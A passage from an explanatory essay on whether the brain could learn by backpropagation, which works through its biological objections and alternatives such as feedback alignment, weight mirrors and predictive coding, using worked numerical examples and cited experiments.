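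Neurons could signal positive and negative errors in several ways. A neuron that normally fires 10 times a second could signal an error of +2 by firing 12 times and −2 by firing 8 times. Predictive coding models assign errors to separate neurons of this sort, while other models send errors to a separate part of each neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. Hinton proposed that a neuron's activity could carry the ordinary signal while its rate of change carried the error. So the objection doesn't rule out a brain that uses errors, but a theory has to specify which of these arrangements, or what similar one, the brain uses.

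### Spikes in place of smooth values

Backpropagation calculates slopes, so it needs activities that vary smoothly. A neuron either fires or doesn't, and an all-or-nothing output has no useful slope. Spikes also give only a rough measure of firing rate over short periods. A neuron firing 20 times a second produces about two spikes in a tenth of a second, so an increase to 22 times a second would be almost impossible to detect in that time.

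Lillicrap and colleagues reply that a train of spikes is often a noisy version of a smooth underlying rate. Gradient descent tolerates a lot of noise if the noise is unbiased, meaning it averages out instead of pushing the weights in one direction. Engineers add random noise to a network's activities during training because this can help the network handle new examples. This practice casts doubt on another objection in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, that backpropagation tolerates noise poorly.

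Hinton argues that noise could be an advantage for a brain. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, or about 100,000 synapses per second of life. A learner with so many adjustable connections and so little data can easily memorise coincidences in its experience, and noise helps prevent this.

The reply works less well if the exact timing of spikes carries information that the firing rate doesn't. Al Mubasher and Awad note that cortical neurons can spike at the same precise times when a stimulus is repeated. Even so, this is the weakest of the standard objections. Engineers already train artificial spiking networks by substituting a smooth curve for the missing slope. This method, called surrogate gradients, still relies on backpropagation.

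### Where the target comes from

Classic backpropagation needs a teacher to provide the right output for every example. Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that "there is no teacher in the brain" telling each neuron in the motor cortex whether to be on or off. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, may be an exception. Its climbing fibres appear to carry a teaching signal, but according to the MIT OpenCourseWare slides there is nothing similar in the cortex.

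Hinton shared this worry. In a 2017 interview with Axios, he said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and that "we clearly don't need all the labeled data". He recommended throwing it all away and starting again. Three years later he co-authored *Backpropagation and the brain*, whose supplement calls the contrast between backpropagation and learning without labels a false dichotomy.

A network can learn to predict one part of an image from the rest, sounds from sights, or the next moment from the present one, and in each case the world supplies the target. Language models learn from text in much the same way. But something in the brain would still have to compare the prediction with what arrived and start sending the error back. Prediction also doesn't supply a target for every kind of learning. Someone learning to throw a ball can see that it missed, but not what each muscle should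 have done.

### Storing and replaying the past

Networks with loops add a further problem. Take a single unit that feeds back into itself through a weight w, so that its activity at each step is w times its previous activity plus a new input. If it starts from zero:

h1 = x1

h2 = w · h1 + x2

h3 = w · h2 + x3

Raising the weight w slightly changes h3, the unit's activity at the third step, at a rate of h2 + w · h1. Correcting an error at that step therefore requires the unit's activities at the first two, so backpropagation through time has to store the whole history. If each step lasts 10 milliseconds, a two-second reach for a cup has 200 steps, and every neuron involved would need to store its activity at each of them.

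Lillicrap and colleagues say it is much harder to see how the cortex could backpropagate through time than how it could learn across layers, and their review mostly leaves the problem aside. That is a big omission, because the cortex is full of loops and most of what people do unfolds over time. The researchers suspect that the cortex relies on approximations such as eligibility traces. They also suggest that fast, temporary changes in synapses may store recent activity, so that the brain can retrieve a relevant moment without going back through everything in between.

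### Estimating the gradient from changes in activity

*Backpropagation and the brain* mainly proposes that feedback can change the activity of neurons in earlier layers, and that the size of each change can serve as the error, so errors don't have to be delivered as separate messages. The supplement shows that, for small changes in an idealised network, this produces the same gradient as backpropagation.

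The two-weight chain is enough to see why. It starts with x = 1, h = 0.5 and y = 1, and the target is 0. Suppose something nudges the output a tenth of the way to the target, so that y falls by 0.1. A feedback connection with the same strength as w2, which is 2, passes this on to the hidden unit, and h falls by 0.2. (The feedback must leave h alone when nothing has nudged the output.) Each weight then changes by its incoming activity multiplied by the change in the receiving unit's activity:

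change in w2 = 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05

change in w1 = 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2

The new weights are 1.95 and 0.3, the same as after a step of backpropagation, but each synapse used only the activity on either side of it. The neurons also don't need to calculate slopes, another requirement that the MIT OpenCourseWare slides call implausible. If a neuron's input changes by a small amount, its output automatically changes by that amount multiplied by the slope.

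Spike-timing-dependent plasticity could carry out the last step. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that a synapse could estimate a change in the receiving neuron's firing rate by comparing how much the neuron fires just after an incoming spike with how much it fires just before. This comparison would produce the classic spike-timing pattern.

But the feedback connection in this example still has the same strength as w2, so the proposal doesn't solve the weight transport problem by itself. In a part of his slides introduced as the point where "the woffle starts", Hinton suggested that the brain could manage without exact return connections if many neurons carried overlapping information. Feedback from similar neurons could then replace whatever was missing.

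### Three claims about the brain

People often discuss whether the brain "does backpropagation" without saying how much they mean by it. *Brains and backprop* asks whether the human brain learns "using gradient descent, by implementing backpropagation", as if the two went together. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine that there are many ways the brain could be doing backpropagation, which only makes sense if the word includes approximations. It helps to separate three claims:

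- The brain runs the algorithm: it sends errors back through copies of the forward weights and combines them with stored activities.
- The brain follows an approximate gradient: its synapses change in roughly the direction that backpropagation would choose for some objective, however they find that direction.
- The brain solves credit assignment in some way: synapses far from an action change so that later actions improve.

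The brain almost certainly solves credit assignment somehow, because people learn skills such as reading that involve many stages of processing. None of the objections is a reason to doubt this.

Weight transport, separate passes and spikes are mainly objections to the claim that the brain runs backpropagation exactly. An approximation can tolerate errors in all three. If the feedback connection in the chain had a strength of 1.5 instead of 2, the calculated gradient for w1 would be 1.5 instead of 2, and w1 would still move in the right direction. Researchers measure how closely a learning rule matches backpropagation by gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the rule's weight change and backpropagation's. It is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The weaker feedback connection gives an alignment of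 about 0.997. The plain Hebbian rule, which raised both weights when both needed to fall, gives about −0.86.

The missing target is a problem for approximations of backpropagation too, because without an objective there is no gradient to approximate. Loops are also a problem for both the exact algorithm and approximations, since even a rough estimate of the gradient needs some record of the past.

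However, approximating the gradient can be a very weak requirement. Any rule that reduces an error through small weight changes must make changes that are positively aligned with those backpropagation would make for that error. Even changing one weight slightly at random and keeping the change if the error falls would qualify. We therefore learn little from the claim that the brain approximates gradient descent unless it comes with a specific objective, degree of alignment and mechanism.

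### Doubts about the approximate gradient

Some critics think that following a gradient is the wrong idea, however the brain might do it. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (Grossberg, 2020) focuses on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The gradient is computed only from the current examples, but following it changes weights that the old abilities also depend on. A local rule that closely approximated this gradient would have the same problem. People forget things too, but learning to drive doesn't usually make them forget how to ride a bicycle.

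Developers often avoid catastrophic forgetting by shuffling the training examples, repeating them many times and freezing the weights at the end. Brains never freeze their weights, though they might mix old experiences with new ones by reactivating memories, perhaps during sleep. Developers have also tried slowing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Grossberg compares repairs like this to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system to make it fit their observations.

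Stephen Grossberg's alternative is adaptive resonance theory, which he introduced in 1976. Its networks use only local signals, and they learn mainly when an input matches an expectation well enough, rather than when it produces an error. In 1988 he listed 17 differences between this theory and backpropagation, nearly all in his theory's favour. The comparison is partisan. Forgetting is still a real difficulty for the view that the brain simply follows the gradient of its latest error.

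The most recent challenge comes from brain imaging. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients from eight artificial vision networks could predict people's brain responses to the same pictures. The gradients could, and they accounted for some brain activity that the networks' forward activities did not. But if errors travelled back through the brain layer by layer, the gradients for different layers should have matched brain activity best at different times, after the forward pass. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the gradients for all layers matched best at the same moment, and no later than the last layer's forward activity did. The arrangement of these matches across the cortex didn't fit the prediction either.

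Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks may share representations but probably learn them in fundamentally different ways. This conclusion is a problem for models in which errors pass back one stage at a time. It is weaker evidence against gradients in general, because the gradients came from the artificial networks' weights and objectives, and a brain with its own objective would have different gradients. The volunteers also only looked at pictures or reported whether they had seen them before, so it isn't clear how much they were learning.

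Researchers have developed several families of learning rules in response to the objections, but most of them deal with only some of the problems:

| Objection | Claim it counts against | Rules that get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback would need copies of the forward weights | Running the algorithm | Feedback alignment, which uses fixed random feedback weights; rules that learn the feedback weights |
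| Forward and backward passes are separate, with activities stored in between | Running the algorithm | Predictive coding and dendritic models, which can handle both kinds of signal at once; eligibility traces |
| Signed errors must stay separate from activity | Running the algorithm | Predictive coding, with error neurons; dendritic models, with separate branches; rules based on changes in activity |
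| Neurons send spikes | Running the algorithm, but only weakly | Rules that treat spikes as noisy rates, including some spike-timing rules |
| The cortex has no obvious teacher | Running the algorithm and following an approximate gradient | Rules that learn by predicting the senses; rules that use reward |
| Loops require a full record of past activity | Running the algorithm and, over long delays, following an approximate gradient | Eligibility traces; fast temporary changes in synapses |
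| New learning overwrites old | Following the gradient of the latest error | Adaptive resonance; any gradient rule combined with reactivation of old memories |

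## Sending errors back through random or learned feedback

Backpropagation needs a return path for errors whose connection strengths match those of the forward path. Information about each synapse could in principle travel back along the axon to the axon's own cell, but such transport is orders of magnitude slower than ordinary neural signals. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) instead sent errors back through connections with random strengths that never changed, and their networks still learned.

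### Random weights on the return path

In backpropagation's formula for a layer's error terms, the errors pass through the forward weights in reverse, Wₗ₊₁ᵀ. Feedback alignment replaces these with a table of random numbers, B, chosen before training starts:

δₗ = f′(zₗ) ⊙ (Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁)

The rest of the procedure stays the same. The slope f′ depends only on the neuron's own state, so it doesn't have to travel between cells.

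Random feedback helps if the signal it sends is, on average, within 90 degrees of the signal backpropagation would send. In a linear network with one hidden layer, output weights W, feedback weights B and output error e, this condition is eᵀWBe > 0. In the two-weight chain, with a single feedback weight b, it means that b and w2 have the same sign. A random b has an even chance of meeting the condition at the start, so learning has to improve the match.

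In the first experiment, a linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs had to reproduce a randomly chosen linear function. Adjusting only the output weights hardly reduced the error, and a form of trial-and-error learning that gave every neuron the same reward was slow. Backpropagation quickly brought the error close to zero, and feedback alignment was just as fast. The signals these two methods sent to the hidden units started about 90 degrees apart. The angle soon shrank, though it never reached zero.

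Lillicrap and colleagues then trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Over 20 runs, the average error on 10,000 unseen images was 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. MNIST is an easy task, so the small difference probably means little, but the network clearly didn't need exact feedback weights. The error was still 2.4% after the researchers randomly removed half of the forward connections and half of the feedback connections between the hidden and output layers, which left a quarter of the neuron pairs connected in both directions.

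The method also worked with more hidden layers and without separate forward and backward passes. A network with three hidden layers of 1,500 randomly spiking units got 1.8% of test digits wrong, even though activity and errors flowed through it at the same time. Daniel Yamins told Quanta Magazine that feedback alignment "doesn't work as bad as you might think it does", although it falls well behind backpropagation on large tasks.

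### How the forward weight comes to match

Useless feedback can become useful, as in the two-weight chain. Let x = 1, w1 = 0 and w2 = −0.5, with a target of 1 and a feedback weight b fixed at 1. Because b and w2 have opposite signs, the error signal initially pushes w1 the wrong way.

It is convenient here to measure the error as the target minus the output, e = 1 − w1 · w2, so that learning adds each change instead of subtracting it. With a step size η, feedback alignment makes these changes:

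change in w1 = η · b · e

change in w2 = η · e · w1

Feedback alignment raises w1, whereas backpropagation would lower it because it would use w2 in place of b. If η is 0.1, the first step takes w1 from 0 to 0.1 and leaves w2 unchanged, because the hidden unit's activity was zero. The output falls from 0 to −0.05, which is further from the target.

But now the hidden unit has some positive activity, so the next step starts to raise w2. Dividing one change by the other gives the path that the weights follow when the steps are very small:

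dw2/dw1 = w1/b

w2 = w1²/(2b) − 0.5

This path is a parabola. Four points along it show what happens to the error and to the gradient alignment with backpropagation:

| w1 | w2 | Output | Error | Gradient alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.58 | −0.33 | −0.19 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1.52 | 0.66 | 1 | 0 | approaches 0.98 |

The error grows until w1 reaches about 0.58. After that, the changes in w2 reduce the error by more than the changes in w1 increase it. Once w1 passes 1, w2 becomes positive, which gives it the same sign as b. The feedback then pushes w1 in the right direction until the error disappears.

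From the same starting point, backpropagation would have made both weights negative, ending near w1 = −0.94 and w2 = −1.06. Both solutions make the network output its input. With feedback alignment, the fixed feedback weight determined which one the network found.

The match with b follows from the update rules. The first weight, w1, accumulates b times the error, and the second weight, w2, then changes by the error times w1. Because the error enters twice, its sign cancels and w2 moves towards the sign of b. With a target of −1, the error would be negative and w1 would fall below zero, but their product would be positive, so w2 would still rise.

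### Alignment in larger networks

Larger networks align in much the same way. The weights into the hidden layer accumulate information about the feedback weights B, and the hidden activity carries that information forward. The output weights W change in proportion to this activity, so they come to resemble Bᵀ, the transpose of B.

Lillicrap and colleagues separated these steps in a network with 1,000 hidden units that was learning a quadratic function. They first froze the output weights, W, and trained only the hidden layer's incoming weights, which did not reduce the error. They then froze the incoming weights and trained W. When they returned to training only the incoming weights, the error fell, because W had aligned with the feedback.

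An earlier version of the study, *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014), analyses a chain like the one above and finds that w2 ends up with the same sign as b from most starting points, but not all. With the same target and feedback weight, a chain that starts at w1 = −2 and w2 = −1 settles near −2.26 and −0.44. Its output is correct, but w2 never has the same sign as b. Starting with weights near zero avoids this.

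The earlier version also proves that feedback alignment reduces the error to zero in certain linear networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes very small steps, independent random inputs with equal variance, and at least as many hidden units as outputs. It also assumes a particular relationship between the starting weights and B. Only starting weights of zero meet this condition for every B. The worked example starts with w2 = −0.5, so the proof doesn't cover it, although the method still succeeds.

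*Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) found that, in the two-layer networks it studied, the weights aligned with the random feedback only when training included regularization, an extra term that usually keeps weights small. A falling error therefore does not prove that the feedback has become informative, because most of the improvement may come from learning in the output weights.

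Some of the remaining angle between this method and backpropagation may be useful. In the linear experiments, when the weights started near zero, W came to act like the pseudoinverse of B, roughly the table of weights that undoes B's effect. If B were exactly the pseudoinverse of W, the errors it sent back would lead to something close to Gauss–Newton optimisation, which takes account of the error landscape's curvature as well as its slope.

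Feedback alignment doesn't need matching weights, but it still needs something to calculate the output error and a way to keep error signals separate from activity. On the second point, Lillicrap and colleagues cite experiments in which extra input to a neuron's dendrites changed whether its synapses strengthened or weakened. This suggests that neurons can receive a separate learning signal, but not that it carries the right error.

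### Sending the output error straight to every layer

In feedback alignment, errors still pass back through one layer after another. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that requirement too. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error e to each hidden layer through that layer's own fixed random weights:

δₗ = f′(zₗ) ⊙ (Bₗ e)

In a linear chain with three weights instead of two, backpropagation computes the first hidden unit's error term by multiplying the output error by w3 and w2. Feedback alignment multiplies the output error by two random numbers, and direct feedback alignment multiplies it by a single random number. In a network with one hidden layer, feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment are the same.

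This resembles the brain's dopamine broadcast, but the output error is a list of numbers rather than a single reward signal. A digit recogniser has ten output errors, one for each digit, and every hidden neuron receives its own random mixture of them, so two neurons can receive opposite signals after the same mistake. *Align, then memorise* (2020) notes that the direct connections also allow parallel training, because no layer has to wait for errors to come back through the layers above it.

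It is less obvious why the random signal should help a layer far from the output. Nøkland argues that as two neighbouring layers follow their own random signals, the weights between them come to link the directions in which the two layers change. The signal that backpropagation would send to the lower layer then starts to agree with the random one. His theorem does not guarantee that the error will reach zero, and it assumes that each example keeps pushing a layer in the same direction throughout training. This assumption is most reasonable for classification, because if the target is 1 and the output is always between 0 and 1, the output can only be too low.

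One of Nøkland's experiments closely resembles the worked example. He froze the first hidden layer of an MNIST network at random weights and trained the layers above it with backpropagation until the training error was about 5%. He then unfroze the first layer and continued training. With backpropagation, the error fell to zero in about 50 sweeps through the data. When he used direct feedback alignment for the first layer instead, the error rose at first, then fell to zero in about the same time.

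In a network with two hidden layers of 800 units, direct feedback alignment misclassified 1.74% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 1.60% for backpropagation. It also trained a network with 100 hidden layers to an error of 3.92%, while backpropagation and ordinary feedback alignment failed to learn from the simple starting weights used in that test. Backpropagation can train very deep networks when the starting weights are better chosen, so this isn't a general advantage. In convolutional networks, direct feedback alignment was clearly worse than backpropagation. Researchers are still extending the method, as in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026).

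Both random-feedback methods depend on the later layers being able to learn. Suppose w2 in the two-weight chain were fixed at −0.5. Backpropagation could still reach the target of 1 by moving w1 to −2, but feedback alignment with b = 1 would keep raising w1, and the error would grow without limit. A brain that used random feedback would therefore have trouble retraining an early stage of processing while later stages stayed fixed.

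Direct feedback alignment also needs long-range connections that carry the output error to every layer. Nøkland suggests that separate neurons could carry the error, so it wouldn't have to travel back through the same cells that carry the forward signal. The route seems to be flexible, because in another test he sent the error only to the first of four hidden layers, then passed the resulting signal forward through the others, and the network still learned MNIST with a test error of 3.9%. But the cortex has no obvious output layer where a single error could originate, and Nøkland leaves open whether the brain has this kind of feedback.

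### Matching changes instead of weights

The feedback weights could also learn to match the forward ones. According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, Zipser and Rumelhart suggested giving each forward connection and its feedback partner the same change at every step. If the two started equal, they would stay equal, and the result would be backpropagation. This doesn't explain how they would come to be equal.

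In 1994, Kolen and Pollack found a way around this by adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ at each step. Call the shared change A. The forward weight w and feedback weight b then change as follows:

change in w = A − λw

change in b = A − λb

Subtracting one from the other removes A, so the gap between the weights shrinks to 1 − λ times its previous size. In the worked example, w2 started at −0.5 and b at 1, a gap of 1.5. If both had received the same changes with a decay of 1% per step, the gap would have halved about every 69 steps, regardless of what the network was learning.

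In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) designed a circuit that could make the same change to two separate synapses in a brain, a step Kolen and Pollack had left unexplained. A forward weight changes by the product of the sending neuron's activity and the receiving neuron's error term. In the circuit, each forward neuron exchanges signals with a partner in the feedback path. The feedback synapse receives the error term as its ordinary input and the activity as its teaching signal, so it can calculate the same product itself. Neither the weights nor their changes have to be sent from one synapse to the other.

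In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Kolen–Pollack learning did about as well as backpropagation. The angle between the forward and feedback weights fell almost to zero within 20 sweeps through the data. With fixed random feedback, the angle stayed above 80 degrees in most layers.

The circuit requires precise wiring and closely matched learning and decay rates in the two paths. Akrout and colleagues point out that some nervous systems do have precise wiring. In the cerebellum of at least some mammals, for example, each Purkinje cell connects with exactly one climbing fibre. Strict pairing may also be unnecessary, or the same neurons could carry both activity and errors if the two signals stayed separate inside each cell. Faster decay brings the weights together sooner but may interfere with learning, and the researchers had no proof that a good balance always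 exists.

### Measuring the forward weights with noise

Akrout and colleagues also proposed the weight mirror, which uses random activity to estimate the strength of the forward connections. Suppose two hidden units feed one output through weights of 2 and −0.5, and each unit's activity is randomly +1 or −1. When both are +1, the output is 1.5. When the first is +1 and the second is −1, it is 2.5. Multiplying the first unit's activity by the output gives 1.5 or 2.5 in every case, and the average is 2, the first unit's weight. The same calculation for the second unit gives −0.5.

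A Hebbian synapse can do this averaging because it changes in proportion to the product of two activities. The weight mirror alternates between two modes. In the first, the network receives real inputs and learns its task. In the second, the forward neurons fire randomly and drive the paired feedback neurons to match their activity, while the feedback synapses learn by a Hebbian rule with decay, which gradually makes the feedback weights proportional to the forward weights. Because this second mode needs no sensory input, it might correspond to sleep, short breaks during practice, or even activity before birth.

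In a 50-layer network, the mirrors kept the angle between the forward and feedback weights within 12 degrees in every layer. The small mismatches accumulated as errors travelled back, so the error signals differed from backpropagation's by up to 25 degrees, with the largest differences furthest from the output.

A brain would need a way to switch the connections between the two paths, so that the forward neurons control the feedback neurons in one mode but not the other. The random activity also has to be independent across neurons, equally strong in each, and centred on zero. A baseline firing rate could stand in for zero, as it could for signed errors. The simplest version tunes one layer at a time, because noise that has passed through a layer of weights is no longer independent across neurons.

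When Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) tried the method in *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, they could not reproduce the reported accuracy, and settings that worked for one network failed on others. The feedback weights did become proportional to the forward weights, but they grew orders of magnitude too large in the first layer and became orders of magnitude too small in the last. In a simplified model with one weight in each direction, they found that the sizes stayed steady only when the decay rate equalled the squared input. Otherwise the weights grew or shrank exponentially. Kunin and colleagues made the method much more reliable by adding another local term, which limits the activity that the feedback weights produce.

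Kunin and colleagues got even better results from rules that pull each feedback weight directly towards its forward partner. Such rules are not local as written, because updating the feedback synapse depends on the forward weight. Kunin and colleagues suggest that neurons might estimate that weight gradually, using a method that Guerguiev, Kording and Richards proposed in 2019. When a neuron barely reaches its firing threshold, conditions are almost the same as when it barely misses, except that it sends a spike. Comparing what happens downstream in the two cases gives an estimate of the forward weight. Guerguiev and colleagues got this to work in small networks. Kunin and colleagues found that their own rule tolerated a good deal of noise in large networks, as it would have to if the weights were estimated from spikes, but those networks used smooth activities rather than spikes.

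## Predictive coding and the claim that it equals backpropagation

Feedback alignment and the weight mirror, like backpropagation, send output errors back along a return path. Predictive coding instead starts from a theory of perception, in which each area of the cortex constantly predicts the activity of another, and the mismatches drive both perception and learning. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential model of the visual cortex based on this idea in 1999. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) trained a network of this kind by supplying the correct outputs. They found that its weight changes could come very close to backpropagation's, although its synapses used only local signals.

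Later papers claimed that predictive coding matches backpropagation exactly in almost any network. It can match exactly, but only with a change that makes predictive coding much less convincing as a theory of the brain. Without that change the two learning rules differ, and some researchers think the difference is an advantage.

### Value units and error units

A predictive coding network has a value unit wherever an ordinary network has a unit, and each value unit has a partner called an error unit. The previous layer supplies a prediction for each value, using the same kind of weighted sum as a forward pass. The error unit's activity is the value minus the prediction. If hₗ stands for the values in layer l, and W and f mean the same as in backpropagation's formula, the errors are:

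eₗ = hₗ − Wₗ f(hₗ₋₁)

The network's energy, F, is half the sum of all the squared errors:

F = ½ Σₗ |eₗ|²

During training, the input units stay at the values of the data and the output units stay at the values of the target. The hidden values are free to move, and they drift in whatever direction lowers F:

change in hₗ = −eₗ + f′(hₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ eₗ₊₁)

The −eₗ term pulls each value towards the prediction for it, while the rest of the formula pulls it towards a value that would predict the next layer better. Updating the values this way is called settling, or inference. Once the values stop changing, each weight changes by the error at its receiving end multiplied by the activity at its sending end. Both numbers are available at the synapse, so the rule is local.

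The resemblance to backpropagation appears when the network has settled. The change in hₗ is then zero, which means that:

eₗ = f′(hₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ eₗ₊₁)

Backpropagation's formula for its error terms has the same form as predictive coding's. But backpropagation uses the activities from the forward pass, and in predictive coding the hidden values have changed since then.

If nothing fixes the output, F can fall to zero. Every value then equals its prediction, as in a forward pass, so a predictive coding network gives the same answers as an ordinary network with the same weights. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses this to switch a network between the two training algorithms. The synapses also don't need a signal to indicate whether a target is present, because without a target the errors fall to zero and the weights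 don't change.

The formula still contains Wₗ₊₁ᵀ, so predictive coding still has the weight transport problem. In Whittington and Bogacz's network, the two connections between a value unit and an error unit always change by the same amount, as in Zipser and Rumelhart's scheme, so they have to start out equal.

### Settling in the two-weight chain

With x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2 and a target t of 0, the energy of the two-weight chain is:

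F = ½(h − w1 · x)² + ½(t − w2 · h)²

The forward pass gives h = 0.5, where the hidden error is 0, the output error is −1 and F is 0.5. Lowering h creates a hidden error but shrinks the output error. The slope of F is 5h − 0.5, so F is lowest at h = 0.1. If each step lowers h by a tenth of the slope, h goes from 0.5 to 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.15, halving its distance from 0.1 each time.

At h = 0.1 the hidden error is −0.4, the output error is −0.2 and F is down to 0.1. Before any scaling by a learning rate, the weight changes are:

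change in w1 = −0.4 × 1 = −0.4

change in w2 = −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02

Backpropagation would change w1 by −2.0 and w2 by −0.5. Predictive coding's changes are in nearly the same direction, with a gradient alignment of about 0.98, but no learning rate could make them equal to backpropagation's. The change in w1 is a fifth of backpropagation's, because the output error shrank from −1 to −0.2 while the network settled. The change in w2 is only a twenty-fifth, because the hidden activity that multiplies the output error also fell to a fifth.

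### Giving the target less influence

The two rules agree when the network already gives the right answer, since neither changes the weights, and they nearly agree when it is almost right. Whittington and Bogacz also found a way to make them agree more closely when the network is badly wrong. They derived F from a statistical model in which each value varies randomly around its prediction, so each squared error in F is divided by the variance of that value. If the output has a large variance, the network treats a surprising target as mostly noise, so the target hardly moves the hidden values.

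Here is what happens in the chain as the output variance increases. The weight changes include an extra factor equal to the variance, to make up for the smaller errors:

| Output variance | Settled h | Hidden error | Change in w1 | Change in w2 | Gradient alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −1.33 | −0.22 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −1.92 | −0.46 | above 0.999 |
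| Backpropagation | 0.50 (forward pass) | | −2.00 | −0.50 | 1 |

Whittington and Bogacz tested variances of 1 and 100 on the MNIST digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 600 units and 20 settling steps per update. With either variance, the network eventually made no errors on the training images and got 1.7% to 1.8% of the validation images wrong, the same as with backpropagation. The network with the larger variance followed backpropagation's progress more closely.

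The limit seems biologically unrealistic. The match improves only as the activity of the error units approaches zero, and a spiking neuron may not be able to signal an error of 0.02 reliably. Whittington and Bogacz call the convergence "more of a theoretical result" and think it unlikely that brains implement backpropagation exactly.

They also doubt that a brain would benefit from the limit. In a small simulation, they trained a network on 2,000 noisy pairs of numbers, with a single hidden value predicting both numbers in each pair. They could then supply either number and let the network fill in the other. When they gave one number a much larger variance than the other, the network reproduced ordinary linear regression, which was the best method for predicting that number but a poor one for predicting the other. With equal variances, the network did nearly as well as the best method in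 both directions. That could suit an animal better, since a child who has learned to say a letter's sound may also need to pick out the letter on hearing the sound.

Some difficulties remain with any choice of variance. Each value neuron needs its own error neuron, and there is no evidence of such pairing in the cortex. Signalling negative errors would require a high baseline firing rate, which pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex, don't usually have. The weights should change only after the whole network has settled, but a synapse can detect only whether the two neurons it connects have settled.

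### Freezing the predictions

In *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) extended the result far beyond simple layered networks. A computation graph is a diagram that breaks a calculation into elementary operations, such as adding or taking a square root, and nearly any program can be drawn as one. They attached an error unit to each intermediate result and let the whole graph settle. They compare the error to tension in a chain. Backpropagation puts all the tension at one end and passes it along link by link, while predictive coding lets it spread until every link is in balance.

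They then built predictive coding versions of convolutional networks and of two kinds of network with loops. The convolutional networks learned to classify house numbers and small photographs. The researchers unrolled the networks with loops over time, as backpropagation through time does. One learned to assign names to categories, and the other learned to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. Accuracy was almost indistinguishable from backpropagation's in every case, but full settling took 100 to 200 steps, each requiring about as much computing as a backward pass. The convolutional version needed roughly 100 times as much computing as backpropagation.

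The paper's abstract claims convergence to "exact backprop gradients", but the chain's weight changes still differed from backpropagation's after it had settled completely. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2021) explains that the exact result depends on the fixed prediction assumption, which keeps every prediction at its value from the forward pass while the hidden values move.

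In the chain, the prediction for the output stays at 1 whatever happens to h, so the output error stays at −1. The hidden value keeps moving until its own error equals w2 times the output error, or −2, which happens at h = −1.5. The weight changes also use the frozen activity, 0.5, instead of the current one:

change in w1 = −2 × 1 = −2.0

change in w2 = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

These are exactly the changes backpropagation makes, but the hidden value is no longer a sensible estimate of anything. If h = −1.5 were used to predict the output, the prediction would be −3, three times as far from the target as the forward pass's prediction. The original energy, calculated with live predictions, would have risen from 0.5 to 6.5, so the frozen network is not minimising the errors that predictive coding is supposed to minimise.

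Rosenbaum shows that ordinary predictive coding could match backpropagation exactly only if every hidden value equalled its prediction, in which case the errors would be zero and there would be nothing to learn. He also points out that the standard statistical derivation of predictive coding doesn't produce frozen predictions. A different derivation might, but for now the assumption has to be added to the theory.

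Rosenbaum proved that once the predictions are frozen, the network settles on the exact gradient in as many steps as it has layers, if each hidden value moves by the full amount its formula gives instead of a small fraction of it. The chain has two layers of weights, so it needs two steps. The first moves h from 0.5 to −1.5, and the second updates the hidden error to −2.

But only one layer's error changes at each step, starting near the output and working back. The calculation is the same as backpropagation's backward pass, and Rosenbaum calls it "backpropagation with extra steps". He concludes that any neural machinery able to run the frozen version could run backpropagation directly, so it is unclear why the frozen version is more plausible.

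He timed the methods on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network for the photographs had 4.6 million adjustable numbers, 141 times as many as the network for the digits:

| Method | Digits | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 8 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Ordinary predictive coding, 20 small steps | 31 seconds | Error grew during training |
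| Frozen predictions, 20 small steps | 29 seconds | 848 seconds |
| Frozen predictions, one full step per layer | 13 seconds | 300 seconds |

On the digits, ordinary predictive coding was about as accurate as backpropagation even though its weight changes differed. Running it for more than 100 steps brought the last two layers close to the true gradient but left the first two far from it, so stopping too soon doesn't fully explain the mismatch. With large settling steps, the values never settled. The same thing happens in the chain, where a step of 0.1 halves the distance to the resting point, but a step of 0.5 overshoots and makes the distance 1.5 times as large.

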